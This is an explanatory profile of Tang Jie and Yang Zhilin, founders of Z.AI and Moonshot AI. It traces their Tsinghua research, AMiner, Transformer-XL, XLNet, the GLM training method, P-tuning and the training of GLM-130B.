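# Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin: the Tsinghua teacher and student behind Z.AI and Moonshot AI

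## Who are Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin?

Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin are Chinese computer scientists. Their companies, Z.AI and Moonshot AI, are among China's leading developers of large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots and coding assistants. Tang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-founded Z.AI in 2019. Yang worked in Tang's laboratory as an undergraduate, earned a doctorate in the United States and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Both companies compete with the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

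The Wall Street Journal profiled Tang and Yang together in August 2026 in *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap*. Hindustan Times (2026) and Mint republished the profile, and the Greek newspaper To Vima carries the full text. The Journal used their careers to explain how Chinese laboratories had got so far so fast, which people in Silicon Valley and Washington were asking that summer.

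Chinese usage puts the family name first, but research papers list the two men as "Jie Tang" and "Zhilin Yang." Z.AI, which long did business as Zhipu AI, is a brand name. The legal entity is Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its Hong Kong shares trade under that name. The Journal implied that the company dropped the Knowledge Atlas name after going public in January 2026, but its *Clarification Announcement* (2026), filed with the Hong Kong exchange on July 7, still has the name at the top. Z.AI's models are called GLM, and Moonshot's are called Kimi, from K2 to K3.1 Pro.

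### What each man does

Tang is Z.AI's chief scientist but does not run the company. Zhang Peng is its chief executive and Liu Debing its chairman. According to Caixin Global (2026), Zhang handles commercialization, Liu handles capital and Tang handles the technology. The three met in Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), the laboratory from which the company grew. Tang is not among the nine directors listed in the July filing.

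Press accounts typically call Tang simply the founder of Zhipu AI, as TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) does. Several of his Tsinghua colleagues were also founders, so China Daily's (2026) "co-founder and chief scientist" is more accurate.

Tang had a good deal of power at Z.AI even without a board seat. In April 2025 DIGITIMES reported that he and Liu were the company's effective controllers. Tang directly owned about 7.4% of it, while Liu controlled about 17.4% of the votes through a shareholding platform. Those figures predate the Hong Kong listing, when new shares diluted the earlier holders' stakes.

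Tang's influence is easiest to see in the research. On the day of the listing, he wrote to employees that the next model, GLM-5, would follow soon, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. In July 2026 he wrote to them about the "Touch High" plan for research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with humanlike ability in all areas. The Journal quoted a July memo, possibly the same letter: "Whoever is first to push the technological limit even an inch higher" would redefine what is possible in every industry. The Journal also reported that Tang is training Z.AI's next flagship model, which the team hopes will carry out research tasks lasting weeks.

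The company's ambitions closely match Tang's own. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives its sole objective since 2019 as "enabling machines to think like humans", which repeats the mission on Tang's personal website nearly word for word. Tang also presents the company's views in public. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reported his argument that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that in November Tang called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own development, a critical path to AGI and warned of its risks for human oversight.

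Yang's position is simpler. Yang is Moonshot's founder and chief executive (Combs, 2026, *Who is Zhilin Yang?*) and its largest shareholder. Caixin Global found in corporate filings that Yang owns about 51.8% of Moonshot's domestic entity. That entity may not be the whole group, so the figure may overstate Yang's share of Moonshot as investors value it. Still, no individual at Z.AI holds a comparable stake. Yang also rarely gives interviews and has no public social media account, whereas Tang argues with Elon Musk on X.

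Profiles disagree about Yang's age. *Genikodaren bakom Kinas AI-chock* (Colliander, 2026) gave it as 34 in August 2026, probably by subtracting 1992 from 2026. Caixin Global reports that Yang was born in November 1992, which makes Yang 33 that August and 34 now. Tang was 49 when the Journal's profile came out, so Tang is about fifteen years older than Yang.

Yang became Tang's student as an undergraduate, by joining Tang's laboratory. Tang called Yang "the best and most talented student" of recent years. InternetUA's *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026), citing CNN, says the remark comes from a 2014 scholarship recommendation, presumably the same nomination for Tsinghua's top academic award that the Journal mentions. Yang's doctoral advisers, though, were Ruslan Salakhutdinov and William Cohen at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

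### Timeline

Most of these dates come from Caixin Global, and several of those for Yang's studies from InternetUA.

- **2006:** Tang completes a doctorate at Tsinghua; the academic search platform AMiner opens.
- **2011:** Yang enters Tsinghua, at first to study thermodynamics.
- **2014:** Tang recommends Yang for a scholarship.
- **2015:** Yang graduates first in the class and goes on to Carnegie Mellon.
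- **June 2019:** Tang and colleagues found Z.AI.
- **2019:** Yang completes the doctorate, in four years.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI introduces its GPT-3 model, and Z.AI commits itself to large language models.
- **August 2022:** Z.AI unveils GLM-130B.
- **Early 2023:** Yang leaves a first startup, Recurrent AI, to create Moonshot.
- **October 2023:** Moonshot launches its Kimi chatbot.
- **January 2025:** The US government puts Z.AI on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the company.
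- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases a cheap, powerful model, and US stocks briefly fall.
- **July 2025:** Moonshot releases Kimi K2.
- **January 8, 2026:** Z.AI goes public in Hong Kong.
- **June 22, 2026:** Z.AI's market value reaches a record after the launch of GLM-5.2.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- **August 2026:** Z.AI releases GLM-5.3.
- **August 2026:** The Wall Street Journal publishes its profile of the two men.
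- **November 2026:** Tang describes self-improving AI as a critical path to AGI.

### What the companies make

A language model is a program that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The model then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The drummer started a", a decent model might give "band" a probability of 0.4, "company" 0.05 and "giraffe" almost nothing. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Repeating these steps can produce whole essays and computer programs. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. GLM-5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, according to Caixin Global.

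The *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers in that calculation. They start as random values, so the model's first predictions are useless, and training adjusts them. The training software runs through a very large amount of real text and checks, at each point, what probability *p* the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, which is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. After each batch of text, the software changes the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty. Later stages of training use trial and reward to improve reasoning and coding.

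When a finished model runs, its parameters stay fixed and each request uses some computation. A company pays for a training run whether or not anyone uses the result, while the cost of running the model grows with every customer. Training and running a model both require advanced chips, so a popular model can leave its maker short of them. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that demand for its computing power had exceeded supply since February 2026.

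The number of parameters is a poor measure of how good a model is, though people often use it that way and the Journal calls it a shorthand for a model's capabilities. Soon after GPT-3 appeared, Z.AI took part in the Wudao 2.0 project, which reached 1.75 trillion parameters. Kimi K2, about four years later, had 1 trillion. By then Z.AI had long since turned away from the giant design because it took too long and cost too much to train. The count does measure size. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in working memory.

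That matters because K3 is an *open-weight* model, meaning Moonshot published the parameters and anyone may download, run and modify them. The Journal and many others call such models open-source. The term is loose because a developer can release the weights but withhold the training data, which others would need to rebuild the model from scratch.

Few customers have the machines to run a model this large. Most of the others will pay to use it through an *API*, which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's output, usually at a price per token. Z.AI's API and open platform brought in 190 million yuan in 2025, about a quarter of its revenue. Most of the rest came from installing models on customers' own systems.

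An *agent* is a language model in a loop with tools. The software gives the model a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program. The model outputs an action, for example running a test, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then outputs the next action, and this may go on for hundreds of steps. Each step passes more tokens through the model, so agents are good business for companies that charge by the token. Z.AI's annual results contain a formula in which the commercial value of AGI equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens customers consume. Nobody has a unit for the upper bound of intelligence, so the formula is a slogan, but it explains why the company cares so much about agents.

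### The Journal's explanation

The Journal makes four main claims about how the two companies reached their current positions, and it supports some with much stronger evidence than others.

The profile first argues that the rise was long in preparation. Tang has worked on machine learning for about 25 years. The state funded university research, and in 2018 it cleared the way for academics to start companies. All this is documented, but the profile doesn't establish that a long history of training good researchers also meant a long head start on the technology itself. Tang's early specialty was data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, and according to Caixin Global, Z.AI committed fully to large language models only after OpenAI had shown GPT-3.

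The second claim is that the people came from a few institutions, Tsinghua above all. Besides Tang and Yang, the Journal points to two more former Tsinghua researchers who founded model companies in Shanghai. The Journal's own most important counterexample is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who went to school in Hangzhou. He started out in computer vision two decades ago and later founded a hedge fund, which spun out DeepSeek in 2023. The claim also has a selection problem, because the profile traces where successful founders studied but gives no count of the Tsinghua graduates who tried the same thing and failed.

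Hindustan Times put the phrase "ingenuity and imitation" at the top of its copy. The Journal's examples of ingenuity are mostly DeepSeek's ways of saving memory and computation, which Moonshot later adopted. It credits Moonshot with optimizing one training technique that DeepSeek adopted in turn. It names no technical invention by Z.AI, which is odd in an article about Tang. "Imitation" covers very different kinds of conduct. Following published American research and hiring people who have worked in American laboratories are both ordinary practices. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, is contentious. Anthropic has accused both Z.AI and Moonshot of doing this on a large scale in violation of its policies. Neither company had commented when the profile appeared, and the Journal said only that some Chinese developers "appear" to have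 distilled American models.

The last claim, that China's best model is only months behind America's best, has the weakest support in the article. It rests on unnamed industry leaders in both countries. Musk predicted in June that China would not match Anthropic's Fable model until the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied, "Won't take that long." Z.AI also said that GLM-5.3 had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. All of these people have a stake in the answer, and the profile cites no independent test. Caixin Global reports one outside measure, the Code Arena ranking for front-end web development, where GLM-5.2 stood second in the world in late June, behind Claude Fable 5. That result is impressive but covers only a narrow skill.

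Other figures in the same article make the claim worth pursuing. The investment bank Jefferies calculated that Chinese technology companies were investing less than a fifth as much as their American counterparts, and researchers at Alibaba and Z.AI said they often get a fifth of the high-end chips available to peers at OpenAI and Google. If the gap in ability really is a matter of months, something has to make up for having less money and fewer chips, perhaps better engineering or borrowed results. The gap may also be wider than the people closest to it like to say.

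## What did they learn and invent at Tsinghua?

Tang stayed at Tsinghua after finishing his doctorate in 2006 because "I thought I could do something big in China," he told the writer Mehran Gul in a remark that To Vima reprinted. His laboratory, the Knowledge Engineering Group, studied data mining and knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between people, places and things. He did not work on language models for most of his career at Tsinghua. The first book in his *Full Publication List* is *Semantic Mining of Social Networks*, from 2015. His Tsinghua department profile, *Jie TANG*, lists his interests as AI, social networks, data mining, machine learning and knowledge graphs. His homepage, *Jie Tang (Tang, Jie) 唐 杰*, now lists AGI first.

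### AMiner

The laboratory's best-known product in those years was AMiner, an academic search engine that Tang launched in 2006 as ArnetMiner. Most academic search engines look for papers, but AMiner looks for people, so users can find out who the experts on a subject are and whom they work with. This requires a profile of every researcher, and researchers don't publish their details in any standard form. *ArnetMiner*, a 2008 conference paper by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, explained how to build the profiles automatically.

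The software searches the web for a name and picks out the page most likely to be that person's homepage. It then cuts the page into tokens and gives them labels such as "position," "email" and "university of doctorate." The labels depend on one another, so AMiner looks for the most probable sequence of labels for the whole page. Tang's slides *AMiner (ArnetMiner)* use the homepage of Ruud Bolle, an IBM researcher with four degrees from two universities, as an example. Only the surrounding words show that "1984" on that page is the date of his doctorate. On 898 hand-labeled pages, AMiner scored 83.4% on F1, a measure that combines accuracy with completeness, compared with 73.6% for a classifier that looked for each property separately.

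Next the software has to attach papers to the right people, which is hard because many researchers share a name. Three people called Yi Li had graduated from Tang's own laboratory, according to his slides. AMiner treats the papers under one name as points in a network and links those that have something in common. A shared co-author has a weight of 0.7, a citation 0.3 and publication in the same place 0.2. Indirect links count too. If one paper is by David Mitchell and Andrew Mark, another is by David Mitchell and Fernando Mulford, and Mark and Mulford have also written a paper together, the two Mitchells are more likely to be the same person.

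The software assigns each paper to the person whose other papers it most resembles, with a penalty for separating linked papers. It then recalculates what each person's typical paper looks like and repeats the process. In a test on 14 names, the method had an average F1 of 91.4%, compared with 80.6% for an older method that ignored the links. The researchers included their own names in the test, which contained two Jie Tangs and 25 Jing Zhangs. The hardest case was probably Lei Wang, a name that 40 people shared, for which the score rose from 51% to 89%. However, the researchers told the software in advance how many people had each name, which a search engine on the web would have to estimate.

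Once the papers are sorted, AMiner can map who has written with whom and find chains of acquaintance between any two researchers. Tang and colleagues later used the dates on joint papers to guess who had supervised whom. If Ada has been publishing for much longer than Bob, and the two write several papers together early in Bob's career, Ada is probably Bob's adviser. A separate statistical model estimates which topics each researcher writes about, so a search for "machine learning" can also find people who use other words for it.

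Tang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Extraction and Mining of an Academic Social Network* that the site had 448,470 profiles and 981,599 publications after two years. Tang's later slides list more than 136 million profiles. They name the publisher Elsevier and China's national science foundation among the site's users, and say the foundation used it to find reviewers for grant proposals.

Modern language models use very little of this technology. The profile extractor relied on pages that people had labeled and on 108,409 features built from types the researchers had defined by hand, whereas a language model learns mostly from raw text. The "language model" that Tang's team tested AMiner's expert search against in 2008 was a formula for counting how often the words of a query appeared in a paper. But AMiner gave the laboratory years of practice in collecting data from the web and running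 a public service, as well as some of the money for the 2019 spin-out.

Kevin Zhong, who worked briefly in the laboratory during a master's degree, told the Journal that the team was "notoriously intense" and that researchers sometimes stayed until 3 a.m. to finish their tests. Tang, who runs marathons and competes in triathlons, always pushed people to test ideas in experiments. Zhong also said that the team had "a real knack" for getting into top journals and knew how to make money from its work. This is one person's memory of a short stay, though Tang's long publication list is broadly consistent with it.

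### Yang's education

Yang grew up in Shantou, a port in Guangdong province, and nearly chose the humanities, according to Caixin Global. Then his high school selected him for its informatics-olympiad program, which prepares students for contests where they write programs to solve mathematical puzzles. He began intensive training at 17, and it got him into Tsinghua.

Yang started at Tsinghua in thermodynamics. According to Caixin Global, he switched to computer science because a Haruki Murakami novel with a programmer in it gave him a romantic idea of writing code late at night. He joined Tang's laboratory and got full marks in every programming course. He also played the drums in a band called Splay, named after a data structure. One of the band's songs won a university prize in 2014, the year Tang recommended him for the scholarship.

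Yang's work with Tang was data mining too. Tang's slides cite a 2015 paper by Yutao Zhang, Tang, Yang and two others on COSNET, a system that finds the accounts that belong to one person on different social networks. It checks that the matches are consistent, so if account A matches B and B matches C, then A has to match C. This is similar to AMiner's name problem, but applied to social networks. The lead author is presumably the Zhang Yutao whom Caixin Global describes as Yang's classmate and later a co-founder of Moonshot.

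Yang learned to build language models at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. One of his advisers there, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, was also head of AI research at Apple, and the other, William Cohen, was a principal scientist at Google. Yang interned at Google Brain and Meta's AI laboratory, and published with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Salakhutdinov wrote on X, as quoted by The National, that Yang had made "truly fundamental contributions to machine learning" as a student. Two of Yang's papers from 2019 support this assessment, even allowing for a professor's generosity towards a successful former student.

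### Transformer-XL and XLNet

Both papers improved on the *Transformer*, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Its central step is *attention*. For each token, the model calculates how much weight to give each of the other tokens available to it, then mixes in information from them accordingly. Long texts take a lot of computation because the model weighs tokens in pairs. A text of 500 tokens has 250,000 pairs and one of 1,000 tokens has a million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work.

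Developers got around this by cutting long texts into segments and processing each one separately. A model could then make no use of a sentence just across the boundary. Transformer-XL, on which Zihang Dai and Yang were the lead authors, keeps the intermediate results from the previous segment and makes them available to the next. *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey of such designs, gives the rule as

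$$\tilde{h}^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1} = \left[\,\mathrm{SG}\!\left(h^{\,n-1}_{\tau}\right) \circ h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}\,\right]$$

Here *h* stands for the lists of numbers that one layer computes for the tokens in a segment, τ is the segment's number and *n* is the layer's. The circle joins the old results to the new ones, end to end. SG, for "stop gradient," means that training treats the old results as fixed, which saves a lot of computation. Each layer extends the network's reach by one segment, so a deep network can draw on many earlier segments. If position numbers restarted with each segment, tokens in different segments would share the same number, so Transformer-XL uses the distance between two tokens instead.

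*Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) reports that Transformer-XL could learn connections 450% longer than an ordinary Transformer could, and 80% longer than the older recurrent networks could. Long memory remained a theme in Yang's work, and the main attraction of the first Kimi chatbot was the length of the documents it could read.

XLNet addressed a weakness in BERT, a Google model that was then the standard for language understanding. BERT is trained to restore hidden tokens, about 15% of a text, from the words on both sides. OpenAI's GPT predicts each token only from those to its left. Using both sides gave BERT an advantage in tasks such as answering questions about a passage, but it predicts each hidden token separately from the others. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) illustrated the problem in *XLNet* with the phrase "New York is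 a city."

Suppose the first two words are hidden and the only candidates are New York and Los Angeles, each equally likely. BERT gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first place, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. Multiplying these probabilities makes "New Angeles" as likely as "New York," at 0.25. XLNet predicts one word first and then uses it to predict the other. Once it has "New," the probability of "York" is close to 1, so "New York" gets the correct probability of about 0.5.

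To combine this with context from both sides, XLNet predicts the tokens of a text in random orders during training, without moving the words themselves. In one round the model may predict "York" from "is a city," and in another "city" from "New York." Over many rounds, the model uses each token to predict every other.

Yang and colleagues trained a version of XLNet on the same data as BERT, with nearly the same settings. It beat the best of three BERT variants on all 11 tests in the comparison. On RACE, a set of reading questions from Chinese school English exams, XLNet scored 77.4% and BERT 75.1%. Against RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT that appeared soon afterward, XLNet's leads were mostly small, and it lost on at least one test. Much of the apparent flaw in BERT's method was due to too little training.

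Training the largest XLNet took five and a half days on 512 of Google's own AI chips, an experiment few universities could have paid for on their own. Two of the six authors were affiliated with Google, and Yang's funding came partly from the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation.

### The GLM method

After his doctorate, Yang returned to China and worked with Tang again while running his first company. They co-authored two papers from March 2021. *GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) introduced the training method that gave Z.AI's models their name. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to get better answers from existing models. Each paper has seven authors, with Yang sixth and Tang last, and lists both men as contacts. In *GPT Understands, Too*, Yang's email address at his first company begins with "kimi-yang." Moonshot released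 its Kimi chatbot two and a half years later.

GLM stands for General Language Model. In 2021 developers had to choose between models like BERT, which understood text well but couldn't write it, and models like GPT, which wrote well but did worse on tests of understanding. Du and colleagues wanted one model that could do both. Their method removes stretches of text, called spans, and trains the model to write them back in.

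Take a sentence of six tokens, x₁ to x₆: "The band played loud songs tonight." Du and colleagues' own example removes two spans, x₃ and x₅x₆, which here are "played" and "songs tonight." Each span leaves a single blank, whatever its length:

> The band ___ loud ___

The training software then shuffles the spans. Say that "songs tonight" comes up first. The model predicts "songs" from the text with its two blanks, then "tonight" from the same text plus "songs," and then a marker that ends the span. After that it moves on to "played," and now it can use "songs tonight" as well. In another round the order may be the reverse. Written as a formula, training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

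$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Z_m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_{\theta}\left(s_{z_i}\mid x_{\text{corrupt}},\, s_{z_{<i}}\right)\right]$$

The text with blanks is x_corrupt, *m* is the number of spans, and *z* is one of the possible orders in which to restore them. The letter E means an average over those orders. Inside the brackets is the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct span, given the text with blanks and the spans already restored. The probability of a span is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, from left to right:

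$$p_{\theta}\left(s_{z_i}\mid x_{\text{corrupt}},\, s_{z_{<i}}\right)=\prod_{j=1}^{l_{z_i}}p_{\theta}\left(s_{z_i,j}\mid x_{\text{corrupt}},\, s_{z_{<i}},\, s_{z_i,<j}\right)$$

If the model gives "songs" a probability of 0.2, "tonight" 0.1 and "played" 0.5, the whole restoration has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, ignoring the end markers. The penalty is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

A rule about which tokens can use which helps a single network combine BERT's way of processing text with GPT's way of generating it. Tokens in the text with blanks can use each other in both directions, as in BERT, but can't use the missing spans, since that would give away the answers. Tokens in the spans can use the text with blanks and any span tokens before them, as in GPT.

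Each token also gets two position numbers. For both "songs" and "tonight", the first is 5, the position of their blank, and the second is 1 or 2, their position within it. The model therefore can't tell from the text with blanks how long the missing span is. This is useful because nobody knows the length of an answer before the model writes it. BERT needs one blank per token, so a user has to guess the length or try several.

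To train GLM to understand text, Du and colleagues removed spans of random length, averaging three tokens, until at least 15% of the text was missing. They also trained it to write by adding rounds with a single blank that covered between half and all of the text. When the blank covers everything, GLM predicts each token only from earlier ones, like GPT and other ordinary left-to-right models.

| Method | Text the model can use | How it predicts | Main drawback |
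|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Everything to the left | Next token, one at a time | No use of words to the right |
| BERT | Both sides | Hidden tokens, each separately | Can't write text directly; needs to know an answer's length |
| XLNet | Both sides, over many random orders | One token at a time, in random order | Needs to know an answer's length; slow to train |
| GLM | Both sides of a blank, plus what it has written | Spans in random order, tokens left to right | Weaker than GPT of equal size at predicting ordinary text |

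The idea of shuffling came from XLNet, which Du and colleagues credited. It is the most direct intellectual link between the two men's work. Yang had developed the idea at Carnegie Mellon and Google, and two years later it was part of the founding method of his teacher's company.

### How good was GLM?

The main test was SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. GLM averaged 77.0 and BERT 72.0 when both had the same size and training data. Smaller versions of the two scored 70.7 and 66.1. When Du and colleagues trained GLM on more data, it reached 82.9, slightly ahead of RoBERTa (81.5) and Google's T5 (81.2), which was about twice GLM's size. They trained this version for only half as many steps as RoBERTa because they lacked resources, and they had far fewer chips than the 512 used for XLNet.

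Part of GLM's five-point lead over BERT came from how Du and colleagues posed the SuperGLUE tasks, using a method other researchers had invented earlier. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. To judge whether a review was favorable, for instance, they added "It's really ___" and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad." In the main comparison, they did this for GLM but not for BERT. BERT's score rose to 73.2 when they gave it the same kind of question, and GLM's fell to 70.0, below BERT's, when they stopped using them.

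Shuffling the spans seemed to help. Without it, GLM's score fell to 68.5, though a variant closer to T5, which used a different marker for each blank, scored 76.0.

Du and colleagues' experiments don't fully support another claim in their summary, that GLM outperformed GPT at the same size. A GLM trained for both jobs was worse at plain text prediction than a GPT model of equal size. It needed about 25% more parameters to come close and about 50% more to do better. They called the weaker result "expected," since training was split between two tasks. It was still awkward for a method promoted as able to do everything, because predicting text turned out to matter most.

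All these models are tiny by present standards. The GLM that scored 77.0 had 340 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 8,000 times as many. SuperGLUE stopped being a useful test of leading models years ago. GLM-130B, which Z.AI released in 2022, still used blank-filling, but the field settled on GPT's design, in which a model reads and writes from left to right. A single simple objective was easier to scale, and enough data and computation made up for not seeing the words to the right. Moonshot's Kimi models use GPT's design, and so do Z.AI's later GLM models, which kept mostly the name from the 2021 method.

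### *GPT Understands, Too*

The other joint paper was a better guide to later developments. Liu and colleagues suspected that GPT-type models seemed bad at understanding because people were prompting them badly. Researchers at the time widely believed that the weakness was inherent to the models.

A *prompt* is the text a user gives a model to get an answer, and its wording can greatly affect the result. In one test, Liu and colleagues had a BERT model fill in the locations of places. It was right 20% of the time when the blank followed "[X] is located in which country or state?" and 51% of the time when it followed "[X] is located in which country? In", even though the model's parameters, and so its knowledge, were the same.

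Their solution, *P-tuning*, replaces the words with numbers. A model first converts every token into a list of numbers. P-tuning puts a few lists into the prompt that don't correspond to any word, and training adjusts them until the answers improve. These lists may work better than the ones for real words. In the tests of factual knowledge, training did not change the model itself.

The biggest gain was for an 11-billion-parameter GPT-style model, which answered 23.1% of factual questions correctly with handwritten prompts and 64.2% with P-tuning. That comparison favors P-tuning, because it was trained on practice questions and the handwritten prompts weren't. Some of the improvement may have come from learning which answers were common. AutoPrompt is a fairer comparison because it also used practice questions, though it searched for real words to use in the prompt. On the same small BERT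 model, AutoPrompt scored 45.2% and P-tuning 52.3%. On SuperGLUE, GPT models with P-tuning scored about as well as BERT models of similar size, and sometimes better.

In the same month, Tang and Yang co-authored one paper that treated left-to-right models as handicapped in understanding and another with evidence that the handicap was much smaller than people thought. Researchers in a new field often back several ideas at once, but the two papers make it hard to credit either man with having seen early on which design would win.

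### Wu Dao

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, supported much of this work. According to *House · Tsinghua University AI*, an unsigned history, Beijing's city government set it up in 2018 with Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. BAAI helped fund GLM, and Tang and four co-authors listed BAAI among their affiliations on the paper. Yang did the same on *GPT Understands, Too*.

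BAAI's largest project was Wu Dao, a family of very large models that was China's most visible answer to GPT-3. Its second version, Wu Dao 2.0, came out in 2021. LabIndex's *Jie Tang (唐杰)*, an online directory entry, says that Tang co-led both versions. The entry isn't a strong source, but a research feature from Tsinghua University also treats Tang as a leader of the project. In the feature, Tang hoped that the next generation of such tools would combine language models with "large-scale knowledge graphs, and logical reasoning," which suggests that he was still interested in his old specialty.

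The same feature describes Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" based on Wu Dao that Tang's team enrolled in Tsinghua's computer science department. According to the university, Zhibing could compose music, reason, react to emotions and write code. That description was generous for the technology of 2021, and a virtual student is the kind of project people build for publicity.

Yang's part in Wu Dao was smaller, or at least less public. Caixin Global says that he participated, and a Tsinghua faculty page lists Wu Dao among his major contributions, alongside XLNet, Transformer-XL and P-tuning, but neither specifies what he did. He was also working on Pangu, a large Chinese-language model from Huawei, at about the same time.

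### How much does one laboratory explain?

The Journal's profile traces both companies to Tang's laboratory. Z.AI grew out of the lab, while Moonshot's connection to it is more through people than technology. Yang met Tang there, did his first research and probably worked with a future co-founder. But his two best-known inventions came from Carnegie Mellon and Google, in years when he wasn't at Tsinghua.

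Tang's own work also drew on people and ideas from outside Tsinghua. Two of the six people who wrote the 2008 AMiner paper worked at IBM's research laboratory in Beijing. Yujie Qian, co-lead author of GLM, was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. GLM's method started from BERT and GPT, two American designs. All of this work was in published papers that anyone in the world could have used.

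Tsinghua had a second center of talent, a small elite program known as the Yao class. Andrew Yao, who had taught at Princeton and won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, founded it in 2005. According to the unsigned history, the program takes about 30 students a year, teaches them in English and involves them early in research. One of the two Shanghai founders whom the Journal mentions came from this program and not, as far as the profile shows, from Tang's laboratory.

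The same history lists Yang as a graduate of the Yao class, probably by mistake. Caixin Global reports that he entered Tsinghua in thermodynamics and switched to computer science. The faculty page mentions the Yao class in several of his colleagues' entries, but Yang's mentions only a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua. The confusion may come from his later position as an assistant professor at the institute Yao founded.

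Many people at that institute have careers like Yang's. Yi Wu graduated from the Yao class in 2014, earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked at OpenAI from 2019 to 2020 before returning to Tsinghua to teach. Others returned after doctorates at Stanford and MIT, some after also working at Google or its self-driving car company, Waymo. Tsinghua was very good at picking students and giving them a reason to return, but many of them, including Yang, did their advanced training in the United States.

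## How did a university lab become Z.AI?

In 2018 China's government cleared the way for researchers at universities and state institutes to start companies and sell their technology. Tang and several colleagues founded Z.AI the next year. To Vima's copy of the Journal's profile mentions the two events together but doesn't name the rule that changed or explain what Tang could not have done before. He was already running a data-analytics platform with clients such as Google and IBM, and it supplied part of Z.AI's funding. The policy probably made it easier to start the company, but Tang seems to have found customers without it.

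### What left the laboratory

The new company had no large language model. Its technical foundation was 13 years of work on AMiner, according to 华商韬略's *1.2万亿！中国团队，挑战美国最强AI，一战封神* (2026), an admiring Chinese business profile of Tang. The GLM method came two years later.

The people probably mattered more than the software. Besides Tang, the main founders were Li Juanzi, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing. Li is a Tsinghua professor who still leads basic research at KEG, according to the market-research firm Finterra (2026), and sits on Z.AI's board as a non-executive director. Zhang is a former KEG researcher with a Tsinghua doctorate, and Liu is a former executive at the Chinese arm of Technicolor, a film-technology company. The investment site Alpha Spread also lists Wang Shaolan, a deputy general manager, as a co-founder. Tang and Li continued their university research while Zhang and Liu ran the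 business. 华商韬略 described the arrangement as a compromise between running the company like a laboratory and keeping it in business.

The company and the laboratory stayed so close that for years it was hard to tell them apart. Their first famous model, GLM-130B, is an example.

### GLM-130B

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, worked mainly in English and was closed to most of the world. Z.AI first responded in 2021 with GLM-10B, a much smaller model with 10 billion parameters, and a platform for selling access to its models. Wu Dao 2.0 was ten times the size of GPT-3, but it was a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. In December 2021, participants in a brainstorming meeting at KEG decided to build a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, as GPT-3 did. It would handle both Chinese and English,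 and anyone would be able to download it.

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually frank history of what followed. Nobody wanted to sponsor such an expensive project and then give away the result. The first attempt, in January 2022, ran on a small number of donated chips, and the team soon found it had badly underestimated the work. Machines failed at random, the software used far more memory than expected, and training ran much more slowly than calculated. In March the researchers were still short of chips, so they adapted their code to several other kinds, including Huawei's Ascend 910.

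Z.AI offered its own computing power on April 26. Training ran from May 6 to July 3 on 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, 768 in all. The training data was 400 billion tokens, about half Chinese and half English.

More than 30 preliminary trials had failed by then. The worst problem was the *loss spike*. The loss is the average penalty for poor predictions, and it should fall as training goes on. In these trials it kept jumping, and some runs never recovered. One cause was that the model did most of its calculations with 16-bit numbers to save memory. These numbers can't go above 65,504, and some scores in the attention step grew past that limit. Switching this step to 32-bit numbers solved the problem.

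Another cause was the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Early in training, the corrections to this layer were often many times larger than those to the rest of the model, and a collapse tended to follow soon after they surged. Zeng and colleagues borrowed a remedy from CogView, an image-generating model that some of them had worked on:

$$e' = \alpha\, e + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{SG}(e)$$

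Here *e* is the list of numbers for a token, and SG means that training treats that part as fixed, as in Transformer-XL. The two parts add up to *e*, so the model's predictions stay the same, but training can adjust *e* only through the first part. Setting α to 0.1 shrinks the corrections to a tenth of their size, which removed most of the spikes.

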